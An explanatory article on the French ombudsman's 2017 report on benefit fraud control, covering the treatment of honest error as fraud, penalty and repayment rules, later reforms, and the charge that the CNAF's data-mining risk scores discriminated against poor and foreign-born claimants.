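# The Défenseur des droits' 2017 report on benefit fraud control and data mining

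## What the 2017 report examined and why

The Défenseur des droits is France's independent authority for defending people's rights against public bodies and for fighting discrimination. The name also refers to the person who heads it, who in September 2017 was Jacques Toubon, a former justice minister. That month he published *Lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2017), which examined how French welfare bodies search for benefit fraud and what happens to the people they suspect. Toubon argued that these bodies were treating honest mistakes as fraud, and that their newer practice of using statistical prediction to choose whom to check risked discriminating against foreign-born and poor claimants.

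### An ombudsman without binding powers

Article 71-1 of the Constitution requires the Défenseur to make sure that state administrations, local authorities and all bodies with a public service mission respect rights and freedoms. An organic law (a statute that sets out how a constitutional article applies) of 29 March 2011 defined the office's powers and merged several older bodies into it, including the Halde, which had handled discrimination complaints. The remit covers benefit funds because they perform a public service. Claimants can write to the office free of charge or see one of its more than 450 local delegates.

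The Défenseur's recommendations are not binding. Under the 2011 law, he may require a body to report, by a date he sets, what it has done about a recommendation. If the answer does not satisfy him, he may formally enjoin the body to act. If it still does nothing, he may publish a special report about it, which is the last step in the procedure. He may also submit observations to a court that is hearing a claimant's case, but he cannot cancel a penalty or a debt himself.

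A letter from Toubon's office can be enough to resolve an individual dispute. A widow whom the Défenseur des droits calls Warda had claimed her allowance on time and kept a stamped copy of the claim. The pension body doubted the stamps and rejected the claim as late, without establishing that they were forged. After Toubon's staff intervened, it accepted the copy and examined her claim.

General reforms are harder to get, because they depend on other people's decisions. The first of the report's 16 recommendations was to rewrite an article of the social security code so that nobody could be penalised without proof of intent, which only Parliament can do. The eighth, a maximum period for suspending someone's benefits during an investigation, needed a government regulation. The funds could have carried out the seventh themselves, simply by giving everyone under investigation a document setting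 out their rights and duties. According to the Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), Toubon's office found in 2019 that the recommendations were proving difficult to put into practice and that some bodies had done much more than others.

### Payment first, verification later

Most of the disputes in the report arise from the way France pays benefits. Local family benefit funds (caisses d'allocations familiales, or CAF) pay family allowances, housing aid and a minimum income, the revenu de solidarité active (RSA). A national fund, the CNAF, directs them. A separate scheme, the MSA, covers farming families.

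For many benefits, the claimant's own declaration is enough to start payments. Claimants state their income, their work and whether they live with a partner, and they must report any change; RSA recipients declare their resources every quarter. Parliament moved towards this system to speed up claims and spare people paperwork. Toubon did not dispute these advantages, but he observed that the funds tend to verify declarations only months or even years after the first payment.

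When a benefit fund is slow to notice an error, a small monthly overpayment can grow into a large debt. If a change in someone's household lowers her entitlement by €100 a month and she does not report it, she will owe €200 if the fund notices after two months and €2,400 if it notices after two years. The French term for such an overpayment is *indu*, whether it results from a lie, a misunderstanding, or an error by the fund.

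Some claimants run this risk far more than others. *Politique de contrôle et lutte contre la fraude dans la branche Famille* (2016), by the sociologists Dubois, Paris and Weill, is a study of the funds' control policy based on interviews with national officials and fieldwork in two CAFs in early 2014. The sociologists point out that claimants in precarious circumstances have unstable lives, so they have more changes to report and more chances to report one late or forget it. These claimants' circumstances are also harder to classify. For instance, whether a person counts as living alone can be a matter of interpretation.

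The same study describes a shift in how inspectors handled that question. In the early 2000s, an inspector who found an undeclared couple, with no sign of deliberate cheating, would often date the relationship from the day of the visit, so the benefit changed only from then on and the claimant owed nothing. A decade later, inspectors were more inclined to set an earlier date and claim the money back. Part of the growth in overpayments therefore came from this change in inspectors' practice rather than from a change in claimants' behaviour.

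### The growth of fraud control since 2004

Benefit fraud became an object of French government policy fairly recently. Dubois and colleagues trace its first official recognition to 1995, when the government commissioned a parliamentary report on it. Toubon dates the real expansion of anti-fraud policy from the health insurance reform of 13 August 2004. A law of December 2005 obliged welfare bodies to prosecute frauds above a certain amount. In 2007 Parliament allowed the family funds to impose financial penalties without going to court, and it widened that power a few years later.

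On 18 April 2008, a decree created the Délégation nationale à la lutte contre la fraude (DNLF), along with a national committee and local committees in the départements. The Comité national de lutte contre la fraude (2016) describes the DNLF as a team of about a dozen specialists, attached to the finance ministry, who coordinated the fight against tax and social fraud, encouraged administrations to exchange data and looked for gaps in the law. The DNLF also pressed the benefit bodies to take up data mining, the statistical analysis of claimants' files to predict which ones contain an irregularity.

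The results climbed quickly. The amount of fraud that the family branch detected went from €101.5 million in 2011 to €247.8 million in 2015, according to the Comité national de lutte contre la fraude, and the number of cases rose by more than a fifth in the last of those years, to 39,934. RSA cases made up 62% of them. Criminal courts were busier too: Dubois and colleagues counted 242 convictions for social fraud in 2005 and 581 in 2012, while convictions for tax fraud fell by 11%. (The category includes some fraud on contributions, but the justice ministry told them that at least 95% of it concerned benefits.)

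None of this shows that claimants were cheating more. The Défenseur des droits quotes Daniel Lenoir, then director of the CNAF, who told *Le Monde* in February 2017 that "it is not fraud that is increasing, it is detection". Dubois and his co-authors add that officials may have begun to class as fraudulent some situations that they would not have classed that way before. The statistics mix all these effects, and the sociologists doubt that anyone can separate them.

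### Complaints as evidence

Toubon took up the subject because, from 2014, his office saw what he called a significant increase in complaints linked to tougher fraud control, most of which reached his local delegates. The account of the method does not quantify the increase. When the report came out, Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, quoted him as saying that social protection took up 40% of his institution's work.

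His staff then questioned seven national bodies: the CNAF, the national funds for pensions, health insurance, the self-employed and farmers, a pension fund for the liberal professions, and Pôle emploi, the unemployment agency. The staff combined the answers with case law, internal circulars and existing research, including the sociologists' study of the CAF.

People whose check went smoothly have no reason to write to an ombudsman, so complaints can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. A well-documented complaint can prove that a fund suspended a pension for years or refused to look at a valid document, and several similar complaints suggest that the rules allow it. The office seems to have wanted more evidence, since for the 2026 report its staff also visited three CAFs and three other local offices to observe the checking procedures.

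The report covers each stage of a case: the definition of fraud, the choice of whom to check, the investigation, the decision that someone has committed fraud, and repayment and appeal. It leaves out employers' fraud on social contributions and the special schemes for certain occupations. Toubon examined how the methods used to fight benefit fraud affect people's rights, and said he did not mean to challenge the legitimacy of fighting it. Beyond the 16 recommendations, the summary issued with the Défenseur des droits' *Lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* raised the idea of a general "right to error" for claimants.

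### How much fraud, and how much unclaimed money

Toubon opened with a few figures meant to put benefit fraud in proportion. The best known is that it made up 3% of all the fraud that French authorities detected in 2015. He took the three components from the DNLF: €672.76 million of benefit fraud, €497.2 million of fraud on social contributions and €21.2 billion of tax fraud. In millions of euros:

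672.76 + 497.2 + 21,200 = 22,369.96

672.76 ÷ 22,369.96 ≈ 3.0%

The sum is right, but the tax figure includes more than fraud. In a reply to a deputy, published in the Assemblée nationale's *évasion fiscale* (December 2016), the finance ministry explained that €21.2 billion was the total of tax reassessments notified in 2015, including penalties. The tax administration collected €12.2 billion that year. Another ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale's records puts the tax itself at €16.1 billion and the penalties at over €5 billion. Since a reassessment may correct an honest mistake as well as a deception, the comparison counts error as fraud on the tax side, which is what Toubon criticised the benefit funds for doing.

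The benefit figure also has problems. The DNLF's next annual review gave €617 million for 2015, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *250 millions d'euros de fraudes à l'assurance-maladie en constante progression*. Health insurance funds reported €231.5 million of that total, including irregularities for which nobody had established an intention to defraud. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les fraudes à l'assurance-maladie ont progressé de 46 % en cinq ans* attributes nearly €131 million of the funds' figure to health professionals, medical transport firms and suppliers. If Toubon's total includes the full €231.5 million, as it appears to, then claimants were not responsible for about a fifth of his "benefit fraud", which if anything strengthens his case.

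More basically, the amount of fraud detected depends on how hard inspectors look, and where. Estimates of total fraud, including undetected fraud, came later. The Haut Conseil du financement de la protection sociale (HCFiPS), a council that advises on welfare funding, put total social fraud at €13 billion in 2024 and €14 billion in 2025. The Défenseur des droits quotes both figures in the 2026 report, with a breakdown of the first: €6.91 billion for the Urssaf, which collect social contributions, €3.87 billion for the family branch and smaller sums elsewhere. Without the Urssaf, the total is about €6.1 billion, mostly on the benefit side. The same report puts tax fraud at €80 to €120 billion.

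The table shows how the 3% moves with each of these choices.

| Basis of the comparison | Benefit fraud (€ million) | All fraud (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 report's figures | 673 | 22,370 | 3.0% |
| The DNLF's later benefit total for 2015 | 617 | 22,314 | 2.8% |
| Tax reassessments without penalties | 673 | 17,270 | 3.9% |
| Tax and penalties collected in 2015 | 673 | 13,370 | 5.0% |
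| Later estimates of all fraud, detected or not | about 6,070 | 92,980 to 132,980 | 4.6% to 6.5% |

The fourth row favours the case against Toubon, because it compares benefit fraud that funds had only detected with tax that the state had actually collected. Benefit fraud is still a small part of the whole on every basis, so Toubon's point about proportion holds, though his exact percentage is less reliable.

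His second figure, that fraud concerned 0.36% of CAF claimants in 2016, is easier to misread. The report presents it as an estimate by the CNAF. Yet the *Le Monde* article it cites for that year reported nearly 43,000 frauds, which is 0.36% of about 12 million, roughly the number of all CAF claimants. The percentage therefore appears to be detected cases divided by all claimants. It is a minimum, and probably well below the true rate. The HCFiPS later estimated fraud in the family branch at €3.87 billion, nearly 16 times the €247.8 million that the branch detected in 2015, and the difference in years is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 0.36% is therefore not evidence that almost no claimants cheat.

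Toubon's third comparison was with non-take-up, meaning benefits that people are entitled to but do not receive. A 2010 survey of 15,000 households, run by the CNAF and the labour ministry's statistics department, led to an estimate that almost €4 billion in RSA went unclaimed each year. That was about six times the €672.76 million of fraud, and Toubon concluded that fraud appeared to be the smaller problem.

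But this compares an estimate of everything unclaimed with a count of only the fraud that inspectors found. When both figures are estimates, the gap nearly disappears: €3.87 billion of fraud across all family-branch benefits, and about €4 billion unclaimed from a single benefit. The two figures are 14 years apart, so this comparison is rough. It also understates non-take-up relative to fraud, because it omits unclaimed housing aid and other family benefits. Non-take-up may well still be larger, but these figures do not establish that, let alone a ratio of six to one.

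Many people still do not claim benefits they are entitled to. The Défenseur des droits cites non-take-up rates of 34% for the RSA and 50% for the minimum old-age benefit in 2026. Checks sometimes reveal that a fund owes a claimant money. But Dubois and colleagues found in 2016 that the funds chose whom to check mainly to recover overpayments, even though, by the researchers' account, cases of people receiving too little or nothing were at least as common.

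## Fraud, honest error and the cost of an accusation

A claimant may be overpaid because she forgot to report a new job or misread a form. She is responsible for the mistake and must repay the money, but she has not deceived anyone. An official who thinks she meant to deceive only suspects fraud. To prove it, the official needs evidence of an act, such as a false declaration, and of the intention to obtain money that was not due.

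French criminal law requires both elements, but in 2017 no statute specifically defined benefit fraud. The term covered several offences, including swindling and forgery, and the authorities used it inconsistently. The Défenseur des droits quotes the DNLF, which defined fraud as an intentional irregularity or omission. It also quotes the social affairs ministry, which referred in November 2016 to "involuntary fraud" by people who did not understand the rules.

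### What Article L. 114-17 allowed

Few cases reached a criminal court. In 2017 a CAF had to refer a case to the prosecutor only if the sum involved reached €26,152, and prosecutors took up about half of the family branch's referrals. In the other cases the CAF could impose a penalty itself, under Article L. 114-17 of the social security code.

The first part of that article allowed the director of a family benefit or pension fund to penalise a claimant for an inaccurate or incomplete declaration, or for not reporting a change of circumstances. It did not mention intent. The second part set a minimum penalty of a thirtieth of the monthly social security ceiling, or about €109 in 2017, for cases where the fund had established an intention to defraud. This separate minimum would have been unnecessary if every penalty had required proof of intent, so a director could lawfully penalise someone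 who had simply forgotten to declare something.

The rules for other benefits were stricter about when a claimant could be penalised. The labour code, for instance, allowed an unemployed person to be penalised for an inaccurate declaration only if the inaccuracy was deliberate. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, had also ruled in April 2011 that a fund must show that the claimant knew what to declare and deliberately failed to declare it. But that ruling helped only people who went to court, so Toubon wanted Parliament to write the condition into the article.

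### What the funds replied

All the bodies that Toubon's staff questioned said they distinguished fraud from error and took care to establish intent. His files suggest that they did not always do this well.

Bruno, who received the RSA, did not think he had to declare that his parents were paying for his shopping and training to help him through a difficult period. The CAF decided that he must have meant to deceive it because he had made so many incorrect declarations. The departmental council, which finances the RSA, looked at the same facts, concluded that he had acted in good faith and forgave his debt. A judge then ruled that repetition alone did not make the omission deliberate. Bruno's mother had listed the payments on her tax return, which suggests that the family was not trying to hide them.

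The CNAF's guidance encouraged the CAF's reasoning. Its decision grid for staff classed a claimant's resources as information that nobody could get wrong by mistake, so they were to infer intent from any inaccuracy. Yet the definition of "resources" varied between benefits. The Cour des comptes, the state audit court, had warned in 2010 that this made it harder to judge whether a claimant had made an error in good faith.

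Toubon also blamed numerical targets. In September 2016 the state had signed an agreement with the MSA, the farmers' scheme, that required it to detect €10.5 million of fraudulent overpayments that year and €500,000 more each year until 2020. He added that funds passed such targets down to individual staff, whose bonuses could depend partly on the amount of fraud they detected. Only overpayments classified as fraud count towards such targets, so an official who is unsure about intent has a reason to classify an overpayment as fraud. This incentive is plausible, but the evidence is thin and its effect is unknown. The figures concern only the MSA, the source for the bonuses is a 2011 talk, and Toubon cites no case in which an official changed a classification to meet a target.

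### From the first doubt to the appeal

A claimant under investigation may lose her income before anyone has decided her case. Pôle emploi stopped one couple's unemployment benefit in January 2015 without explanation and asked them for further documents only in September. A pension fund withheld a man's pension for more than five years because it doubted the certificates proving he was alive, and he died before he could benefit from the €49,782 it eventually paid. Neither body was a CAF, and the CNAF told the Défenseur des droits that CAFs do not, in principle, suspend payments during a check unless the claimant obstructs it or no longer qualifies. The ministry rejected a general time limit as unworkable because cases differ too much in seriousness and complexity.

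The inspector may also have to decide whether the claimant has a partner, since the RSA depends on the income of both members of a couple. The civil code defines cohabitation as a stable and continuous shared life between two people who live as a couple, so sharing a flat is not enough. Toubon argued, based on case law, that a fund must show both pooled finances and an emotional relationship. One fund nevertheless advised its staff to presume that two people were a couple whenever one had housed the other free of charge for more than six months.

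Valentin's wife left him in 2012. During an investigation in 2014, the CAF noticed that they still had a joint account, which they used to pay for their child. On that basis alone, the departmental council concluded that he had hidden a relationship with her, suspended his benefits and demanded €16,850. It cancelled the debt after Toubon's office intervened. Otherwise, Valentin would have had to prove that he was not in a relationship, which is close to impossible. The CNAF sent the CAFs new guidance on the question in October 2018. In 2026, however, the Défenseur des droits still found that funds tended to treat a shared address, or a separated parent's continued involvement with the children, as a sign of a couple.

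If the fund considers a penalty, the claimant has a right to be heard. The fund must tell her what she is accused of and give her a month to answer before the director decides. On 7 July 2016, a CAF told a man by letter that he was guilty of "fraudulent manoeuvres" and that the director had decided to fine him €235, but the same letter invited him to send comments within a month. On 22 July, before that month was over, a housing solidarity fund refused to help with his electricity bill, citing fraud.

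CAFs also entered people in a national fraud file while they were only suspects. The letter that asked one woman for her side of the story also said she would be in the file for three years. Another claimant persuaded his CAF that his omission was unintentional, but it removed his name only after Toubon's office stepped in. The CNAF has since decided to abolish the file.

Jean owed Pôle emploi €1,950 because of false declarations, and the agency took the whole sum at once, which left him €4 to live on in March 2016. The rules were meant to leave a debtor in his position about as much as the RSA for a single person, which was €535 a month in 2017. This protected minimum applied to Jean even though he may well have cheated. After the ombudsman's office intervened, Pôle emploi returned the money so that he could either appeal or ask to pay in instalments.

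Contesting a decision was complicated, even when a single CAF had paid all the benefits. The Défenseur des droits gives the example of a claimant accused over three of them:

| Decision contested | First appeal | Then |
|---|---|---|
| RSA overpayment | President of the departmental council | Administrative court |
| Back-to-school allowance overpayment | The CAF's appeals committee | Social security court |
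| Housing aid overpayment | Director of the CAF | Administrative court |
| Penalty | Whoever imposed it | Social security or administrative court |

Winning one of these appeals did not necessarily settle the others. A social security court found that one woman had no partner and was entitled to family benefits. Her CAF still demanded the RSA debt, which it had based on the same supposed partner, because she had not appealed against it separately. Many people gave up and asked their CAF to forgive the debt instead, often without realising that this meant acknowledging they owed it.

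### Why the label costs poor claimants most

Classing an overpayment as fraud removes two protections for the claimant. A fund can forgive an ordinary overpayment if the claimant cannot afford to repay it, but not a fraudulent one. It can normally reclaim only two years of ordinary overpayments, but up to 20 years of fraudulent ones. In practice, CAFs generally stopped at two years, partly because their systems did not always hold older records. Losing these protections does more harm to someone who lives on benefits than to someone who can repay from savings.

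The most important of these is personal insolvency relief, under which a commission can reschedule or cancel debts that a household cannot pay. The consumer code excludes debts to welfare bodies from this relief if they arise from fraud. Either a court decision or a penalty imposed by the welfare body itself counts as proof of fraud, so a welfare body could protect its own claim by penalising the debtor.

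In a circular of 31 August 2012, the CNAF advised CAFs to assert "as a precaution" that a debt was fraudulent if the claimant entered insolvency proceedings before the CAF had decided whether there was fraud. If the commission was not convinced, the CAF should quickly impose a penalty, "even of a symbolic amount". The circular pointed out that Article L. 114-17 covered any incorrect declaration or omission. It also recommended targeting people born outside the European Union.

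This is the report's best evidence against the funds' claim that they distinguished fraud from error. They could penalise a claimant for an incorrect declaration alone and then treat her debt as fraudulent because of the penalty, so she could lose insolvency relief without anyone having proved that she lied. The circular does not show how many CAFs followed the advice, and the CNAF later told the ombudsman that they no longer applied it.

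On 5 March 2015 the CNAF issued another instruction, on repayment. The law required CAFs to calculate monthly deductions from a family's size, income and housing costs, whether or not the debt came from fraud. The CNAF made an exception for fraud and allowed CAFs to withhold up to 100% of benefits. CAFs did not always withhold that much. One claimant was told that the rate was 50% for files that included the RSA or certain disability benefits, and 100% for the rest. Even a flat rate of 50% ignores the rent and the number of children, and Toubon considered the exception illegal.

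### The right to error

Parliament took up his main recommendation within a year. In 2018, while it was debating a bill on relations between citizens and the administration, Toubon submitted opinions to the special committees of both houses, asking them to reserve financial penalties for fraud. The resulting law of 10 August 2018 created a right to error. People who break a rule for the first time, or make a factual mistake about their situation, are not penalised if they correct it on their own initiative or when the administration asks them to. The protection does not cover fraud or bad faith.

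The same law amended Article L. 114-17, so that a fund can no longer penalise an inaccurate declaration or an unreported change if the claimant acted in good faith. This exception may matter more to claimants than the general right, because it is not limited to a first mistake. Under both provisions, the claimant still has to repay the overpayment.

Toubon reviewed the results in the Défenseur des droits' *Le droit à l'erreur, et après ?* (2019). More than six months after the vote, the social security directorate had not issued instructions for applying the law. The national health insurance fund had answered none of his recommendations. Complaints about benefit fraud to his head office had doubled from the year before the 2017 report to the year after, though he acknowledged that the report's publicity might explain the rise.

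Parliament instead made repayment harsher in cases of fraud. In October 2018 the CNAF reminded CAFs that the personalised calculation also applied to fraudulent debts, but only if the claimant asked for it. Two months later, the social security financing law for 2019 allowed funds to increase the deductions by up to 50% in cases of fraud. The Défenseur des droits objected that this turned a repayment plan into a second punishment. Because her CAF was keeping all her benefits, one mother of four whom his office had helped was living on little more than €670 a month, while her rent was €750.

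### Intent, hearings and repayment in 2026

By 2026 the law was clearer, but the Défenseur des droits found that funds still often inferred intent from the facts alone. A CNAF protocol requires inspectors to record a suspicion of fraud when a claimant has spent more than 92 days abroad in a year, made two incorrect declarations of resources or left a change unreported for more than six months. One CAF recorded a suspicion for every overpayment above €5,000 that it found in a document check. The two-declaration rule resembles the reasoning the judge rejected in Bruno's case, but it creates only a suspicion, and a committee must examine the file before the director decides that there was fraud.

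It is doubtful that the committees offer much protection. In 2023 they classed 92% of the files before them as fraud. The funds point out that staff remove weak cases at earlier stages, which alone could explain a high rate. But some committee members may have helped to build the case, and they have little time for each file. Toubon had wanted an independent committee to hear appeals against penalties. Parliament instead abolished the internal appeal and required an opinion from a committee of fund administrators only for losses above a threshold, which was €15,700 in 2025.

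The right to be heard now depends on the type of benefit. Since 2023, funds have had to add 10% to any fraudulent overpayment to cover their costs. CAFs announce this surcharge together with the accusation and the possible penalty, so the claimant can respond to all three at once. Pension and health insurance funds impose it before formally telling her that they suspect fraud. The letters may also give too little detail for the claimant to respond. One CAF demanded nearly €14,000 and a €1,300 penalty from a woman who had not declared her invalidity pension, and treated the omission as proof of intent. The ombudsman's office pointed out that the form was confusing and that she had been ill, and the CAF withdrew the accusation.

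Few people obtain that result without outside help. The MSA's mediators are not allowed to take cases of proven fraud. At one CAF whose mediator could take them, mediation cleared only one file suspected of fraud in 2024.

CAFs have become better at applying the personalised repayment plan, but they now apply several plans to the same person. The CNAF confirmed that up to three can run at once, for the overpayment, the surcharge and the penalty. One mother of three earned €735 a month and received about €1,370 in benefits. Her CAF set the deduction at €180, raised it to €270 because of the fraud, then took that amount twice, once for the debt and once for the penalty. She lost €540 a month, three times what the CAF had first calculated she could afford. If the 10% surcharge had existed at the time, a third plan would have brought the total to €810.

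## The argument that data mining leads to discrimination

CAFs can examine only some of their claimants closely. Until about 2010, local staff mostly chose which ones, either because a caseworker had doubts about a file or because a fund decided to look at a particular benefit. Since 2011, CAFs have relied increasingly on a risk score that the CNAF calculates centrally. Toubon's charge of discrimination concerned the use of this score to select claimants.

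### How the CNAF built its first score

The idea of using data mining came from an accountant at the Dijon CAF, who was frustrated that the usual methods did not catch organised fraud on housing aid. He learned that American companies and public agencies used it, and he began testing it after moving to the Bordeaux CAF. His team collected about 3,000 files in which CAFs had already found fraud and looked for what they had in common.

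Such a collection contains only the kinds of fraud that inspectors have already thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues explain that the CNAF moved to a random sample in 2009. It drew 10,500 files a year from the whole country, without any prior suspicion, and sworn inspectors checked all of them on paper and on site. The statisticians could then see which characteristics were associated with overpayments.

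*Des chiffres et des droits* (Dubois, Paris and Weill, 2018) describes the models that the CNAF used from 2010 to 2014. Its statisticians examined more than 1,500 possible characteristics and built five logistic regressions, formulas that turn a set of characteristics into a probability. Four covered income, family, housing and work, and the fifth combined the strongest predictors from all areas.

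In the family model, claimants who lived alone, or alone with one child, had almost twice the risk of those whose partner had a salaried job. Supporting a child over 18 also raised the risk, as did a low income, especially if housing took more than 35% of it. The combined model added unemployment or inactivity and some administrative details, such as a social security number not yet certified.

Each file's score was the highest of its five results. A score of 0.3 meant an estimated 30% chance that the file contained an overpayment, whatever the cause. Toubon described data mining as a way to calculate the probability that a claimant would commit fraud. That description fits the Bordeaux experiment better than the national model.

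The CNAF updated the scores every month and sent the riskiest files to the CAFs, which had to give them priority over caseworkers' requests. The share of on-site checks triggered by data mining rose from 23% in 2011 to 63% in 2016, while the share triggered by caseworkers fell from 51% to 20%.

Inspectors did not know why a file had a high score. One complained to the sociologists that he kept being sent back to the same people, sometimes after only twelve months. The sociologists also watched an inspector visit a widow, a year after her husband's death, to check that she still lived alone. They found that inspectors tended to treat a file's selection as a sign of fraud, although the score predicted only an overpayment.

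### Toubon's case against data mining

The Défenseur des droits argued that a fund cannot predict irregularities without marking some groups as risky, which spreads the idea that those groups are more inclined to cheat. Toubon's clearest example was the CNAF's August 2012 circular, which advised targeting people born outside the European Union.

Toubon thought that data mining also affected poor people indirectly. Unstable work and low income seemed to trigger alerts, and in 2014 the share of RSA recipients was 40.6 percentage points higher among the claimants checked than among all claimants. CAFs checked poor people more and so found more overpayments among them, which then seemed to confirm the prejudice against them. He concluded that this violated the European Convention on Human Rights and a French law of 24 June 2016 against discrimination on grounds of poverty.

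Daniel Buchet, who ran the CNAF's risk and fraud department, told the sociologists that its models described files, not people. This is a weak defence, since most of the variables the sociologists list describe a person's family, work or income. Toubon could say only that poverty "seemed" to trigger alerts, but the sociologists confirmed in their 2018 article that low income and having no job raised the score.

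### What the 40.6 points measure

Toubon took the 40.6-point gap from the 2016 study by Dubois and colleagues, where it applies only to on-site checks. The gap was 10.4 points for document checks, which reached 3.3 million claimants in 2014, compared with about 198,000 for on-site checks. His phrase "the population checked" therefore makes the 40.6-point figure sound much broader than it is.

The gap is very large for on-site checks, however. About 2.3 million of the 11.3 million claimant households, or 20%, received the RSA in 2013. If the share was similar in 2014, RSA recipients made up about 61% of those checked on site and were roughly six times as likely as other claimants to face one of these checks. On-site checks are also the most intrusive, and the overpayments they found averaged €3,071, compared with €976 for document checks.

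It is harder to show that data mining caused the gap. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each group's share of on-site checks and its share of all claimants.

| Group | 2006 | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum income recipients (RMI, then RSA) | +41.3 | +31.6 | +37.8 | +40.6 |
| Monthly income below €500 per adult equivalent | +25.1 | +21.6 | +31.1 | +33.6 |
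| Lone parents | +16.4 | +18.1 | +25.2 | +29.2 |
| Households with a child aged 18 to 25 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +24.4 | +23.7 |
| Single people without children | +9.1 | +5.4 | −9.0 | −11.6 |

The gap for minimum income recipients was slightly larger in 2006, before the national score existed, than in 2014. CAFs were already concentrating on these claimants through local targets and caseworkers' suspicions. The fall between 2006 and 2010 is hard to interpret, because the RSA replaced the RMI in 2009 and covered more people.

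Households with an adult child are better evidence of the model's effect. Supporting an adult child was one of the characteristics that raised the score, and these households went from barely over-represented in 2010 to over-represented by 24.4 points by 2013, when data mining triggered 53% of on-site checks. Lone parents and the poorest households also became more over-represented, while single people without children went from over-represented to under-represented. Other changes in control policy may have contributed, but data mining seems likely to have strengthened an existing focus on poor claimants and changed which of them inspectors visited.

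### Why more checks produce more cases

Toubon's point about over-checking is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 10% of the files in each contain an irregularity. A fund checks 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, choosing at random within each:

First group: 1,000 × 20% × 10% = 20 cases

Second group: 1,000 × 5% × 10% = 5 cases

The first group accounts for 80% of the cases, so it looks far more dishonest if the fund publishes only the number of cases. But checks find cases at the same rate in both groups, 10% (20 out of 200 and 5 out of 50).

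A model trained on the fund's own checks could make this worse. If its designers treated every unchecked file as correct, the first group would appear to have 20 irregular files per 1,000 and the second only 5. The model would rate the first group as four times as risky, the fund would check it even more, and the next version of the model would be less accurate still. The Bordeaux team's collection of known frauds carried a similar risk. The CNAF's random sample avoided it, because every claimant had the same chance of selection and inspectors checked every file in the sample.

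Toubon presented heavier checking as one reason among others why CAFs found more overpayments among people on minimum benefits. It can't be the whole explanation, because low income and lack of work predicted overpayments even in that random sample.

The RSA's quarterly declarations and its rules on couples probably also lead to errors. In 2013 the RSA accounted for 35% of the money that CAFs identified as overpaid, compared with 5% for family allowances, which went to about twice as many households. But it also accounted for 40% of the arrears that CAFs found they owed claimants. Errors in both directions suggest that the benefit is complicated and claimants' lives are unstable, more than that cheating is widespread.

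A random sample does not remove every bias either. Inspectors still had to decide, for instance, whether a woman who said she lived alone had a partner. If they were too quick to conclude that lone mothers had partners, the model would assign lone mothers a higher risk because of those mistakes. Neither publication by the sociologists measures how often this happened.

The sociologists report how often on-site checks revealed an overpayment in 2014. The rate was 33.1% for lone parents and 45.6% for couples with one child. It was 34.7% for claimants outside the workforce and 50.4% for those in work. The groups that CAFs checked most had the lower rates. The sociologists suggest that constant checking of the poorest claimants leaves inspectors less to find, while rare checks on better-off households become more productive.

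On these figures, CAFs might have found more overpayments by moving some visits from poor claimants to working households. But they may have visited working couples mainly when they had a specific reason for doubt, and extra visits would then have found less. Even so, these rates are better evidence for the charge of over-checking than the 40.6 points, because they reflect what the checks found.

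### Birthplace, nationality and the 2012 circular

The birthplace instruction is Toubon's strongest evidence of deliberate targeting, but it was addressed to staff and does not show that the model used birthplace. The CNAF also denied using nationality. At a hearing on 28 February 2013, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Mission d'information sur les immigrés âgés* (2013), Buchet told deputies that the models relied on family situation, work, resources and benefits, not on nationality. The CNAF's president, Jean-Louis Deroussen, said that checks never targeted nationality, and Benoît Parlos, the head of the DNLF, said the same.

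Six months earlier, the CNAF had told CAFs to target people born outside the EU. The denials may have been literally true, because birthplace and nationality are different. The instruction covers a French citizen born in Algeria but not a Moroccan citizen born in France. Toubon blurred this distinction when he quoted an instruction about birthplace and then stated, without giving a source, that the CNAF regarded nationality as a risk factor.

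The model could have disadvantaged immigrants without using either. For example, recent arrivals are probably more likely than other claimants to have an uncertified social security number, which raised the score. The sociologists give no breakdown of scores by origin that would settle the question.

CAFs could also single out immigrants without any statistics. In 2008, inspectors at a hostel in Argenteuil asked to see the passports of residents who received housing aid, and the CAF suspended payments to those who were absent or did not produce one. It restored the payments after they complied. The Halde recommended in April 2009 that CAFs adopt methods that better respected non-discrimination. Deroussen still defended the checks in 2013, arguing they had revealed that some claimants had died and others had left France months before.

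### Could the CNAF have justified the difference?

Discrimination is direct when an authority treats someone worse because of a protected trait such as origin. It is indirect when a rule that looks neutral puts people with that trait at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Targeting people by birthplace raises the issue of direct discrimination, while a score that rises as income falls mainly raises the issue of indirect discrimination.

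Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination in the rights the Convention protects, including on grounds of national origin or wealth. In *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights applied it to welfare. The Court treated emergency assistance as a property right and found that Austria had discriminated against a Turkish worker by refusing it to him because he was not Austrian. The Assemblée nationale's records show that the Halde had already relied on this judgment.

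A check differs from a refusal, because a CAF that applies the rules correctly takes away only money the claimant was not entitled to. Toubon answered that people checked because of their birthplace are more at risk of losing benefits. This is reasonable, because CAFs sometimes wrongly suspended payments or alleged fraud, and people who are checked more often are more exposed to those mistakes.

But Article 14 allows differences in treatment that a state can justify, and Toubon did not examine whether the CNAF could do so. In *Gaygusuz*, the Court required very weighty reasons for a distinction based solely on nationality. In *Carson v. United Kingdom* (2010), which Toubon also cited, the Court applied the article to pensions but found no discrimination against pensioners living abroad.

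The most plausible justification for the birthplace instruction is the rule that RSA recipients may not spend more than three months a year abroad. The government wanted more effective residence checks at the time. The Ministère du Travail, de l'Emploi et de la Santé's *Circulaire DSS no 2012-32 interministérielle du 23 janvier 2012* (2012) extended new targeting methods to the whole country after a trial in 14 départements, and left the CNAF to decide the details. The trial also covered housing aid, undeclared work and other subjects. Overall, 25% of its checks found an overpayment, compared with less than 21% of ordinary checks in 2010. The ministers advised caution about the comparison because many ordinary checks were not aimed at suspected fraud.

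Those results do not show that birthplace predicted anything, or even that the trial used it. The same circular also listed more direct evidence of where people lived, such as medical reimbursements, tax residence and school enrolment, which would have made it hard for the CNAF to defend birthplace as a criterion.

The argument about poverty is less clear-cut. The 2016 law added "particular vulnerability resulting from the economic situation" to the list of forbidden grounds. The law came after the 2014 figures and the models that the sociologists described, so Toubon could apply it only to later checks. A CAF must also be able to verify claims for a benefit reserved for people on low incomes, which means checking poor people.

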